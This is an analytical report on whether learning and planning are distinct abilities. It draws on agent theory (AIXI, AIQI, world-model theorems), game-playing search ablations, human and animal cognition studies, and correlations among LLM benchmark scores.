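Whether Self-AIXI plans depends on the definition. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes it as "entirely replacing planning", and Catt and colleagues also list it as an agent that doesn't plan, but they use "planning" and "search" to mean the same thing. If planning means choosing actions by working out where they lead, Self-AIXI still plans, because it uses a world model to forecast the results of each action. It omits only the search through its own future choices. Catt and colleagues also compared rough, computable versions of Self-AIXI and AIXI.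 The Self-AIXI version did better in three test environments and equally well in two.

Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, also works without the forecast, because it has no world model. It records how much reward followed each action over a fixed number of turns, learns to predict that total, and takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from an occasional random move. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually gets as close to optimal behaviour as its designer wants, if the predictions it can consider include the correct ones. So a general agent can eventually act almost as well as the best planner without planning.

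The guarantee applies only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes. It also assumes that AIQI learns from its own experience. Suppose AIQI instead studies the records of a walker who always took the empty branch at the second fork. In the records, going right never leads to a reward, so AIQI goes left. An agent with a map could see that going right and then taking the other branch gives a reward of 1, even though nobody has done it. Kim and Lee prove that in some cases of this general kind AIQI remains suboptimal, while AIXI learns to act optimally from the same records.

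### What a competent planner has to know

AIQI always pursues the same reward, whereas the theorem proved by Richens and colleagues covers agents that can take on new goals.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can always see which state it is in and the chances of moving between states never change. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. In one example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

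The agent's chance of achieving each goal only has to be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. With δ = 0.1, for example, it must succeed at least 45% of the time on a goal that the best possible agent achieves half the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can see how such an agent chooses, and nothing else about it, can work out how the environment behaves. More exactly, they can estimate the probability P that a given action in one state leads to a particular next state, with an error of at most:

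√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent pairs of goals that it can't achieve together and see which it pursues. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of pushes. A tester tells the agent to push it 100 times and achieve one of two goals, either that the door opens at most 60 times or that it opens more than 60 times. Each goal requires a different first action, which shows the agent's choice. A competent agent chooses the second goal. If the tester repeats the offer with 61, 62 and so on, the agent will switch somewhere near 70. The tester can use that switching point to estimate how often the door opens, so the agent's choices must contain that information.

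Longer goals allow more precise measurements. For the 70% door and δ = 0.1, the maximum error with two sub-goals is 68 percentage points, so the measurement gives almost no information. The maximum error falls to 22 points with 11 sub-goals, 7 points with 101 and 2 points with 1,001. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals with 1,001 sub-goals must still encode the door's behaviour to within 7 points.

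Richens and colleagues prove that competence doesn't imply a world model in agents that look only one step ahead. An agent choosing between two switches to light a lamp only has to know which is more likely to work. It will press the same switch whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 9% and 8%, so we can't infer the chances from its choice. Even a perfect score on one-step tasks therefore doesn't show that a system has a world model, which it would need to be competent across many long tasks.

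Real agents rarely meet a standard that applies to every goal, so Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents that didn't. They trained these agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the environment's behaviour with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), as its title indicates, extends the theorem to agents that can't observe their whole environment.

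This is good evidence that broad planning ability depends on knowledge of the world, but weaker evidence that it depends on the ability to learn. The theorem applies to any competent agent, including one whose engineers typed in the door's 70% by hand. Someone who thinks the abilities are separate can therefore accept the theorem and point to the satellite navigator, which plans with a map its maker supplied. The reply is that nobody has a ready-made map of a new research project or a company's internal politics, so a system that plans in such settings has to learn about them.

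An excellent world model doesn't guarantee good planning either. Richens and colleagues note that an agent could learn a world model and still fall short of the theorem's standard because of errors in planning. The theorem also doesn't show that a competent agent uses its world model to plan, only that its choices contain one. Lepori and colleagues' grid experiment is a practical example of knowledge without the ability to apply it.

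Planning well in one environment can also take less knowledge than adapting to a new one. Suppose a machine's start button always turns on a green light and a hum. An agent can plan with this machine if it knows that the button produces both. If someone unscrews the bulb, the agent also needs to know whether the light causes the hum, which it did not need to know while the machine was intact. Richens and colleagues reach this conclusion about planning and adapting by comparing their theorem with Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem on agents that adapt to changes in their environment. A system could therefore be excellent at pursuing new goals in a familiar setting but poor at coping when the setting changes.

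### When the data has to be found

An excellent learner can still learn slowly if the data it needs rarely turns up. Suppose a lock has ten steps, and at each one you press left or right. A wrong press ends the attempt, and you start again from the first step. You can see how far you got. If you press at random, each attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so opening the lock takes 1,024 attempts on average.

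You can do much better by going back on purpose to the first step you haven't tested. On each attempt, you repeat the presses you know are right and then guess from there. A wrong guess ends the attempt, but because there are only two choices, it also shows you the right press for that step. You can therefore fail at most ten times, so the lock opens by the eleventh attempt, and on average it takes six.

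A perfect memory doesn't close this gap. Suppose someone else presses at random while you watch and remember everything. You can't find out the tenth press until you see an attempt that gets past the first nine, and only one in 512 does. You would wait 512 attempts on average to know the whole combination, even though you learned all you could from each one. Gwern's argument that learners benefit from choosing their own data is about this kind of gap.

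The same problem affects AIQI. If the only reward comes from opening the lock, AIQI has no reward to learn from until it first opens the lock by chance. Its guarantee still holds, because 1,024 attempts are negligible in the long run. But a 30-step lock would take over a billion random attempts, compared with at most 31 for someone who returns to the untested step.

The better strategy, "repeat what worked, then guess", is a simple rule that a programmer could build into a machine with no general ability to plan. The rule works because there is only one route through the lock. Suppose instead that the ten steps are rooms in a building, you start in a different room each day, and some doors lock behind you. To try a new door, you first have to find a route to it through the part of the building you already know. Finding that route takes planning, and it gets harder as the building grows.

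A learner can avoid planning if somebody else collects the data. Anyone who reads the records of a careful explorer's eleven attempts will know the combination without having planned anything. So learning in a given environment may depend on planning, but the learner doesn't have to do the planning. Bengio and colleagues want a similar arrangement for their Scientist AI.

### Switching search off in a game program

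Researchers have tested this in game programs, where they can turn search on or off and compare the results. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a model of how a game works by playing it, then uses that model to search ahead. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, needed a programmer to give it the rules. At the time, programs that learned without such a model were far behind in games that require exact lookahead, such as chess and Go.

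MuZero's world model predicts only what the search uses, such as the reward for a move, how good the resulting position is and which moves are worth considering there, rather than what the next screen will look like. The search follows promising moves through these simulated positions and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training then teaches the network to guess that better move first. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a loop in which search improves training, which in turn improves later searches.

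Search therefore does three jobs in MuZero. It produces the answers the network learns from, it chooses moves during training, which determines what data the program gets, and it chooses moves when the program plays for a score. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separated these jobs on eight tasks, including two Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board and controlling simulated bodies. Scores were scaled so that an untrained program gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

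| Where the program uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looks one step ahead) | 46.7% |
| Only to produce the answers it learns from | 68.5% |
| Only to choose moves during training | 66.7% |
| In training and when playing for a score | 100% (by definition) |

The third row shows the lock problem in a real program. Search was used only to bring the program into more useful positions, not to produce the answers or choose the final moves, and the score rose by 20 points. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that planning helps MuZero mostly during learning.

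They also found that deep search was often unnecessary. Looking two steps ahead worked surprisingly well, even in Go, although the hardest reasoning tasks needed more elaborate search. The learner that scored 46.7% in the first row still planned a little, because it looked one step ahead, so its score doesn't quite measure learning without planning. The median can also hide differences in how much planning each task needs. Balancing a simulated body takes less foresight than Sokoban, where one bad push can make the puzzle impossible.

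Another of their experiments, which trained agents on some mazes and tested them on new ones, bears directly on general ability. When the world model was good enough, planning helped the agents cope with small differences between the training and test mazes, but it didn't produce strong generalisation by itself. This makes sense because if an agent's world model is wrong about a new maze, looking further ahead with the same model will often just add more errors.

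### Paying before the game or during it

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training can replace search in the game Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, then varied how many positions a program could examine before each move, from 1 to 512.

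On the largest board, a program given ten times as much computing for training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much for search. At that rate, a program that needs 225 units of search per move to reach some standard would need 15 units with ten times the training, and one unit with a hundred times the training. Search can't be reduced further, because searching a single position amounts to playing the network's first guess.

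Jones had expected that improving play would take much less computing during the game than during training, and was surprised that the two traded so evenly. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move for the position on the board, while training has to improve the program's play in every position it might meet. On this account, computing is better used on search for an unusual problem that comes up once, and on training for a kind of problem that comes up many times.

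AlphaZero trains by playing against itself, and it searches before every move in those games. A well-trained Hex network can play without much search because it learned from a great deal of earlier search, so its performance doesn't prove that learning can replace planning.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks of the type used in language models to play chess without explicit search. The best reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memorising positions, because chess has far too many. It learned from ten million games in which Stockfish, a leading chess engine, had used search to judge the possible moves, about 15 billion judgements in all. Even so, Ruoss and colleagues report that none of their networks could copy Stockfish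 perfectly.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a similar network, though its developers wanted it to play well rather than faithfully copy a search program. As an example of long-term planning, the paper shows the network finding a famous king march from a game by the English grandmaster Nigel Short. A human player would have to look several moves ahead to understand why the king should advance. The network chooses each move without an explicit search, and someone watching only the moves couldn't distinguish it from a player who looks ahead.

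A network without a search program may still be planning. Richens and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2025 in which networks without a built-in world model may have developed some planning. To find out whether a chess network does the same, researchers would have to look inside it or test it in positions where trained judgement and real lookahead would lead to different moves.

### Outside the game

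In a single game, a program can play strongly with very little search during a match, as Ruoss and colleagues' chess network does, or with very little learning, as Deep Blue did. These examples are weaker evidence about broad systems, mainly because a game's rules stay the same between training and the match. A program can also easily practise a game millions of times.

Suppose the chess authorities changed how the knight moves. Once Stockfish's programmers updated the rule, its search would immediately find legal and often sensible moves, even if its judgement of positions was a bit off. The chess network would have to learn from new games, and somebody would have to run a search to judge them. A month-long project is more like the changed game than ordinary chess, because many of its problems will be new and nobody will have searched through them in advance for the system to learn from.

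These experiments also provide little evidence about the kind of learning that worries the manager, because they measure how well a program plays after a huge amount of practice at one game. A network that needed billions of judgements to learn chess could be very bad at working out a new rule from three examples. None of the experiments compares fast learners with slow ones to see which plan better.

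Yudkowsky could accept all these results, because his claim is about broad systems. The theorem supports part of that claim, since an agent that handles many long goals must contain an accurate model of its world. But neither the theorem nor the game experiments show that a system that learns such a model will get good at using it to choose actions.

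## Do learning and planning come apart in people and animals?

People learn and plan across a wide range of tasks, so they are a better comparison for a broad AI system than a chess program. Psychologists have rarely measured both abilities in the same people, but a group at the University of Heidelberg designed a test that comes close to doing so.

### Learning a system, then steering it

The test, MicroDYN, measures what psychologists call complex problem solving, the ability to deal with an unfamiliar system that you have to explore before you can control it. In one problem, the player trains a handball team. Three sliders each set the amount of one kind of training, and the screen shows the team's motivation, power of throw and exhaustion, but the player doesn't know which training affects which outcome. For about three minutes, the player moves the sliders, watches what changes and draws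 arrows on a diagram to record the connections. This diagram determines the learning score. The program then shows the correct diagram, sets a target for each outcome and gives the player four moves to reach all the targets. These moves determine the steering score.

Steering takes a little planning. In problem 4, for example, each notch on slider B raises outcome Y by two points, and each notch on slider C raises both Y and Z by two points. If the target is to raise Z by four points and leave Y unchanged, the player has to foresee that pushing C up two notches will also raise Y, and pull B down two notches at the same time.

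Wüstenberg, Greiff and Funke (2012), in *Complex problem solving*, gave eight of these problems to 222 university students. Four of the problems show how differently the two halves can turn out:

| Problem | Students who drew a completely correct diagram | Students who reached all the targets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86% | 50% |
| 5 | 90% | 74% |
| 6 | 21% | 47% |
| 8 | 7% | 70% |

Most students found the connections in problem 4, but half of them missed the targets even with the correct diagram in front of them. In problem 8, where one outcome keeps growing by itself, very few students drew the system correctly, but most could control it once they had the diagram, perhaps helped by seeing the result of each move.

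One half of a problem can be hard while the other is easy, even if the same people are good at both. To find out whether they are, we need the correlation across people. Wüstenberg and colleagues quote a correlation of 0.77 between learning and steering in MultiFlux, an earlier test of the same kind. If the scores follow a bell curve, the better learner of two randomly chosen people is also the better steerer about 78% of the time. The true overlap may be smaller, because MultiFlux measured learning by asking people to predict the system's next values, which also required them to apply the rules.

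In MicroDYN the correlation seems to be at least as high. Students' scores on a reasoning test correlated 0.63 with learning and 0.56 with steering, and reasoning had no detectable effect on steering beyond its effect on learning. If reasoning affected steering only through learning, the correlation between learning and steering would be about 0.89 (0.56 divided by 0.63). If there were also a small undetected direct effect, the correlation would still be near 0.8. Even so, a statistical model with two abilities fitted the results clearly better than a model with one. Learning and steering are therefore distinct in these students, but a student's learning score is a good predictor of their steering score.

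Wüstenberg and colleagues conclude that students who reasoned well steered the system well because they had learned more beforehand. This is a little surprising, since everyone had the correct diagram while steering. Their explanation is that handling the system during exploration teaches people something they can't learn from the diagram.

The distinction matters more when a score is used as a proxy for something else. *Dynamic Problem Solving* (Greiff, Wüstenberg and Funke, 2012) divides performance into gathering information, building a model of the system and forecasting. This division fitted the data from two samples of students, one of 114 and one of 140, but only model building predicted school grades. In the Heidelberg study, learning also predicted grades beyond what reasoning predicted, while steering did not. Wüstenberg and colleagues suggest that schools ask pupils to acquire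 knowledge more often than to control a system. They suggest looking for uses of the steering score elsewhere, such as among factory workers who operate machines.

In *Lost in Transition*, Nicolay, Krieger and colleagues (2020) used records from ninth-grade students in Finland to study the gap between acquiring knowledge and applying it. They found that a significant share of the students who had worked out how a system behaved then failed to control it. There can be many such people even if the two abilities are highly correlated.

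MicroDYN is still weak evidence about long projects, because four moves with feedback after each one require very little foresight. The Heidelberg students were also a fairly uniform group. Correlations tend to be lower in such groups, which can make one ability look like two, so Wüstenberg and colleagues call their two-ability result tentative.

### Patients who couldn't organise their errands

*Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (Shallice and Burgess, 1991) describes three people with injuries to the prefrontal area, at the front of the brain. All three scored well on tests of intelligence, language and perception, and two also did well on various tests designed to detect frontal damage. But all three had severe difficulty fitting several fairly simple tasks, such as errands, into 15 to 30 minutes, and they typically spent too long on one task.

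Shallice and Burgess offer a narrower explanation for this apparent case of intelligence without planning. They ruled out problems with memory and motivation, and argued that the patients couldn't bring an intention back to mind after a delay unless something in front of them prompted it. For example, a patient might plan to spend ten minutes in the bakery and then go to the post office before it closes. Nothing in the bakery would remind them to leave, so they could still be there when the post office closes, even though they had planned well. That is closer to a failure of execution than of planning.

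*Binet's Error* describes goal neglect, a related effect that the neuroscientist John Duncan studied. People watch pairs of letters and digits flash past and have to follow a few simple rules, such as reporting only the letters on the right until a cue tells them to switch sides. They often fail to follow the rules, even though the tester checks that they understand and remember them.

Duncan also questioned whether patients with frontal damage keep their intelligence. Intelligence tests measure both stored knowledge and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without prior knowledge. A patient who has lost some fluid intelligence may therefore still get a normal overall score.

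If so, a loss of fluid intelligence might explain the other deficits. Roca, Manes and colleagues (2014), in *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*, report that this loss entirely explains frontal patients' poor results on some classic tests, such as card sorting, in which patients have to work out a sorting rule that changes without warning. But Roca, Duncan and others (2010) found deficits that remained after they accounted for fluid intelligence. One appeared when patients had to divide their time among several jobs involved in running a hotel, a test much like Shallice and Burgess's.

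Other researchers have disputed even the first result. Verbal fluency, the ability to produce many words quickly, is among the tests that Roca and colleagues say fluid intelligence explains. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* reports that frontal patients scored 0.46 standard deviations below healthy people on fluid intelligence but 1.30 below them on fluency, and that adjusting for the gap in fluid intelligence didn't remove the gap in fluency. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* cites a study that found no link between frontal damage and one common test of fluid intelligence, and treats the question as unresolved. It is fairly safe to say that people can lose the ability to organise a set of tasks while remaining good at short problems, but much less certain that the lost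 ability is planning.

Amnesia provides some evidence that learning and planning are linked. According to *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, people whose amnesia prevents them from remembering their past also can't think about their future. This suggests that people draw on memories of their own lives to plan them, though remembering events is different from learning a new rule.

Evidence from brain damage also can't settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and Ngo. These patients grew up with both abilities, and their injuries show that an adult can lose part of one and keep the other. But Yudkowsky's claim is about whether a mind will acquire planning as it becomes a strong general learner.

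### Is intelligence the ability to learn?

Woodrow argued in *The Ability to Learn* (1946) that intelligence can't simply be the ability to learn, because people with higher intelligence scores did not reliably gain more from practice. In a 1938 study, he had 56 people practise seven tests for 39 days and also gave them intelligence tests. Guilford (1967), in *The Nature of Human Intelligence*, describes the idea that intelligence is the ability to learn as the leading historical conception.

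Gagne (1967), in *Learning and Individual Differences*, complained that the tradition of intelligence testing had thrown an "obscuring shadow" over research on how people differ in learning. He wrote that psychologists could call what they measured "learning ability" only by arbitrary definition.

Gains are hard to measure, however. Woodrow warned that a five-point gain may represent much more improvement at one part of a scale than at another, and that his conclusions would probably change considerably on a scale with equal steps. A typist who goes from 20 words a minute to 30 has gained more speed than one who goes from 90 to 95, but it isn't obvious who has learned more.

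Gains are also noisy because they combine the errors of two tests. Suppose 90% of the variation in scores on each test reflects real differences between people, and scores before and after practice correlate at 0.8. If scores are equally spread out on both tests, only half of the variation in gains reflects real differences between people, since (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. Measurement error could therefore partly explain a weak correlation between gains and intelligence.

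Even with that allowance, Woodrow's result is a reason to use the word "learning" carefully, because it may cover more than one ability. Working out a rule from three examples is much like solving the reasoning puzzles in an intelligence test, but getting better at a job over 39 days may depend on something else. A month-long project needs both kinds of learning.

### Apes and ravens that save tools

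In animals, planning is hard to tell apart from learning. In 2006, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught orangutans and bonobos to get food from an apparatus with a tool. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose between the tool and three useless objects. The ape had to leave the room and could use the object it chose only when it came back, an hour later in most of the experiments and 14 hours later in one. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath ran a similar study with ravens, with delays of up to 17 hours. Both pairs of researchers concluded that the animals planned.

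Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, ran both studies on simulated animals that can't imagine the future at all. They learn only by associating actions and objects with what follows, using two rules:

Δv = α(u + w′ − v)

Δw = α(u + w′ − w)

Here v is the value of taking an action in some situation, and w is the value of the situation. u is the inborn value of whatever comes next, which is 6 for good food and 0 for a tool, and w′ is the value the animal has learned to give to whatever comes next. The learning rate, α, is 0.2.

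Ignoring a small penalty that Lind subtracts for each action, the first success raises the value of the apparatus from 0 to 1.2 (0.2 × 6). On the second trial, picking up the tool leads to an apparatus now worth 1.2, so the tool's value rises to 0.24. On the third trial, it reaches 0.62. With enough training, the tool becomes worth almost as much as the food, so the simulated animal will usually take it without predicting anything about the next day.

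Lind ran 500 of these simulated animals, and their behavior matched the main patterns in both studies. Like the real ravens, they preferred the tool to a small immediate snack, which Kabadayi and Osvath had taken as a sign of self-control. When Lind removed the second rule, the animals stopped learning to take the tool and increasingly chose the snack. So the simplest kind of learning can't explain the results, but a slightly richer kind that includes the second rule mostly can.

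The match was worst for the last ape experiment. Two new apes could earn the food by bringing the tool back, without using it, and they did so only 2 times in 16. Mulcahy and Call had reasoned that apes following only a learned link between tool and food should do as well here as when they used the tool. Lind replies that the link was less clear in this experiment and that the delay made it harder to learn. His model also doesn't cover birds that store food, which probably have inherited abilities for it. He claims only that researchers can't rule out associative learning, which is weaker than showing that apes and ravens don't plan.

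Osvath and Kabadayi defended their result in 2018, defining flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond what the animal can currently sense, in areas where it has no inborn tendency to do so. Lind points out that his simulated animals meet this definition. They don't meet this report's definition, because they never work out where an action leads. Like AIQI, they choose by learned value without a world model.

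Other animal studies are ambiguous too. *Great apes can defer exchange* found that chimpanzees and orangutans can keep an object and trade it for food much later, which an earlier study had failed to find. But the apes had so much training that, according to the paper, they may simply have been choosing an object that had often brought them food. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that scrub-jays store food where they expect to go without breakfast, while Canada jays do not. It also reports that some experiments of this kind have failed to replicate.

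*Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* argues that associative learning can't explain everything birds do. Chicks with no previous experience can get around a barrier by first moving away from the thing they want, so if this counts as planning, they didn't have to learn it.

One way to tell the explanations apart is to make the food unappealing after training, then offer the tool again without further rewards. An animal that works out what the tool will get it should lose interest at once, while one that relies on the tool's stored value should keep choosing it for a while.

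### Why people may be a poor guide to AI models

The high correlation in MicroDYN was measured in people who have the same basic kind of brain and broadly similar upbringings. Almost everyone grows up learning rules and planning days, journeys and games, so a fast learner has had plenty of chances to become good at planning too.

AI models differ in what their developers trained them on and chose to improve. One developer might train a model on millions of rule puzzles and almost no tasks that take more than one step, while another works mainly on long tasks. Children's schooling is not this uneven. AI scores could still share a general factor, because developers copy one another's methods and train on much of the same text. Those reasons are unrelated to why human scores share one.

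It is therefore reasonable to predict a student's steering score from their learning score. As with chess, though, a proxy that works for people may fail for a new AI model.

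## Do AI models that do well on learning tests also do well on planning tests?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, including agentic ones. This is much less certain for learning and planning, because researchers have rarely given the same models real tests of both. Most of the evidence instead compares ordinary tests of mathematics, science and programming with agentic tasks, which require some planning but also many other skills.

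### How similarly do benchmarks rank models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compares benchmarks using rank correlation, a measure of how similarly two tests order the same models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The formula is:

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose one test ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four models differ by one place between the two rankings, so the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

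Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. (Elsewhere on the same page, Epoch AI counts 15 benchmarks and gives the last two figures the other way round. That is probably a slip, since it would mean that tests of different subjects give more similar rankings than tests of the same subject.)

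These correlations are higher than psychologists usually find in people. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different cognitive tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

Predictions based on a correlation of 0.73 can still be far off. If a learning test and a planning test had an ordinary correlation of that size, predicting each model's planning score from its learning score would typically produce errors about 68% as large as those from guessing the average planning score every time.

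Some of Epoch AI's benchmark pairs also have only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated tests would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Chance is unlikely to explain a high median over so many pairs, but the correlation for any one pair may be far off.

### Progress makes unrelated abilities look related

A more serious problem is that the models come from different years. Epoch AI warns that models released far apart will rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark. Its example is data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. The data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and the newer model will do better at practically anything.

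Similarly, taller children in a primary school know more words on average because they are older. Among children of the same age, height is a very poor predictor of vocabulary.

Suppose that learning and planning scores are unrelated among models released in the same year. Both scores average 20 in the first year, 50 in the second and 80 in the third, and each has a standard deviation of 10 within each year. A researcher pools equal numbers of models from the three years.

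The yearly averages differ from the overall average of 50 by −30, 0 and 30, which adds a variance of (900 + 0 + 900) / 3 = 600 to each score. The spread within years adds another 10² = 100. The two scores share only the 600, so their correlation is 600 / 700, or about 0.86.

That 0.86 would not help someone choose between two models from the same year. If the correlation within each year were −0.5, perhaps because developers who worked on one ability neglected the other, the pooled correlation would still be high, at (600 − 50) / 700, or about 0.79.

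If the yearly averages were closer together, at 45, 50 and 55, two unrelated abilities would have a pooled correlation of only 0.14. We should therefore expect lower correlations in studies of recent models alone, even if the abilities are linked in the same way.

The benchmarks behind the 0.73 may still be related, but a high correlation across models released over several years is compatible with a strong link between two abilities, a weak link or no link. To find out which, a researcher has to compare models of similar age or remove the effect of progress statistically.

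In a master's thesis at Oxford, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) similarly measured how strongly scores on different tasks correlate after accounting for model size. The data covered 4,395 language models and 19 short multiple-choice tasks, such as spotting sarcasm or keeping track of shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each score from the model's number of parameters and correlated the prediction errors, to see whether a model that does better than expected for its size on one task also does so on others. The average correlation fell to 0.48.

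Model size therefore accounts for part of the agreement between scores on different tasks, but a good deal remains unexplained. The rest need not come from a common ability, because better training data, for instance, could also raise a model's scores on many tasks without making it larger.

### How many dimensions does a table of scores need?

Correlations compare two tests at a time. To summarise a whole table of scores, researchers often use principal component analysis. The first principal component is the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation.

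Suppose the table contains only a learning test and a planning test, with equal spreads and a correlation of 0.73. The first principal component is then the sum of the two scores and accounts for (1 + 0.73) / 2, or 86.5%, of the variation. The second is the difference between the scores and accounts for the other 13.5%. A model that learns very well and plans very badly is average on the first component and extreme on the second. A large first component therefore means that models with such uneven scores are rare in the table, but learning and planning could still be different abilities.

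Researchers use a related method, factor analysis, to look for hidden abilities that explain what the tests have in common. The method sets aside whatever is specific to each test, including measurement error. If one hidden ability explains much of the variation across many tests, researchers call it a general factor.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) looked for factors in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. It found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation. Each benchmark's correlation with the factor (its loading) was between 0.77 and 0.94.

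Two of the ten benchmarks were agentic. One has the model work at a command line, and the other has it use tools to deal with customers. Their loadings were 0.83 and 0.82, almost the same as that of MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic knowledge. This is some of the best evidence that models which answer exam questions well also do well on tasks that take several steps. However, this pattern may partly reflect progress over time, because the 156 models almost certainly include both older and newer ones. None of the ten benchmarks tests whether a model can learn a new rule.

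Earlier studies found different numbers of factors. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and 12 tests, and found a general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. Ryan Burnell and three co-authors (2023) analysed only 29 models and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

Kearns thinks the dominant factor in studies like these mostly reflects model size. When Kearns analysed the 19 tasks in the usual way, one factor made up 72% of the variation that the factors explained. When the analysis took size into account, the two largest factors made up 41% and 36%.

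But that analysis also replaced the usual straight line between ability and score with a curve. Kearns ran another version with the curve but without size, and the two largest factors made up 41% and 37%. So the curve split the dominant factor in two, and the evidence that this factor is really size is weaker than it first appears. The result is still a reason to be cautious about counting abilities this way, since the count can depend on a technical choice about the shape of a line.

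Researchers can use the dimensions underlying benchmark scores to predict performance without knowing what those dimensions represent. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) reduced ordinary benchmark scores to a few principal components and used them to predict how models would do on other tasks, including agentic ones. Such predictions could help a manager who is considering a model for a month-long project. They are only useful while new models follow the same pattern as earlier ones, and a model trained very differently may not.

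### From scores to abilities

The curve that Kearns used comes from item response theory, a set of methods that psychologists use to score exams. In its simplest form for multiple-choice questions, the theory gives the chance of a correct answer as:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, c is the chance of guessing correctly, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

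On a question with four options, c is 0.25. If a model's ability equals the question's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, its chance is about 80% when a = 1 and 96% when a = 3. Researchers who have only a model's average score on a benchmark can use the same formula, but Kearns notes that they must then assume all the questions are equally hard.

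The Epoch Capabilities Index uses S-shaped curves like this to combine many benchmark scores into one number. It covered 39 benchmarks when Epoch AI published *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, researchers can estimate each benchmark's difficulty and compare models that never took the same test. This allows comparisons across many years, even though old tests become too easy for new models.

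The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores for each model, and cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task that METR's agents could complete. Both measures were rising over time, so the pooled-years problem also applies to this apparent link between general capability and long tasks.

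A single ability can't describe a model that learns well and plans badly. Researchers can add a second ability to the formula in two main ways. In a compensatory model, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other, because the formula adds them:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

Here θ₁ could be learning, θ₂ planning and d the overall difficulty. In a noncompensatory model, the test-taker needs both abilities, because the formula multiplies a separate curve for each:

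p = c + (1 − c) × [1 / (1 + e^(−a₁(θ₁ − b₁)))] × [1 / (1 + e^(−a₂(θ₂ − b₂)))]

To see the difference, set the difficulties and the guessing rate to 0, and a₁ and a₂ to 1. Then compare a balanced system with a lopsided one:

| System | Learning | Planning | Compensatory | Noncompensatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| Lopsided | 3 | −3 | 50% | 5% |

The two systems are equally likely to succeed under the compensatory model, but the lopsided system nearly always fails under the noncompensatory one. A month-long project is probably closer to the noncompensatory case, since learning the client's business very quickly doesn't make up for doing the work in an order that can't succeed. A manager who relied on an average of learning and planning scores would then badly overrate the lopsided system.

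### Agentic tasks against vision and mathematics

Epoch AI also ran a principal component analysis on the data behind its index. The first component, which Epoch AI calls general capability, accounted for about half the variation. All the large benchmark weights on this component were positive, so a model that did better on any of those benchmarks scored higher on it.

The second component had large positive weights on simulated office work, operating a desktop computer and running a factory in the video game Factorio. It had large negative weights on understanding video, predicting where a falling ball will land and the hardest level of the FrontierMath benchmark. A model scores high on this component if it is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its general capability would suggest.

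The five models with the highest scores were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five with the lowest were all made by OpenAI. This fits Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on agentic coding. We would also expect this kind of result if developers can improve some abilities more than others by choosing what to work on.

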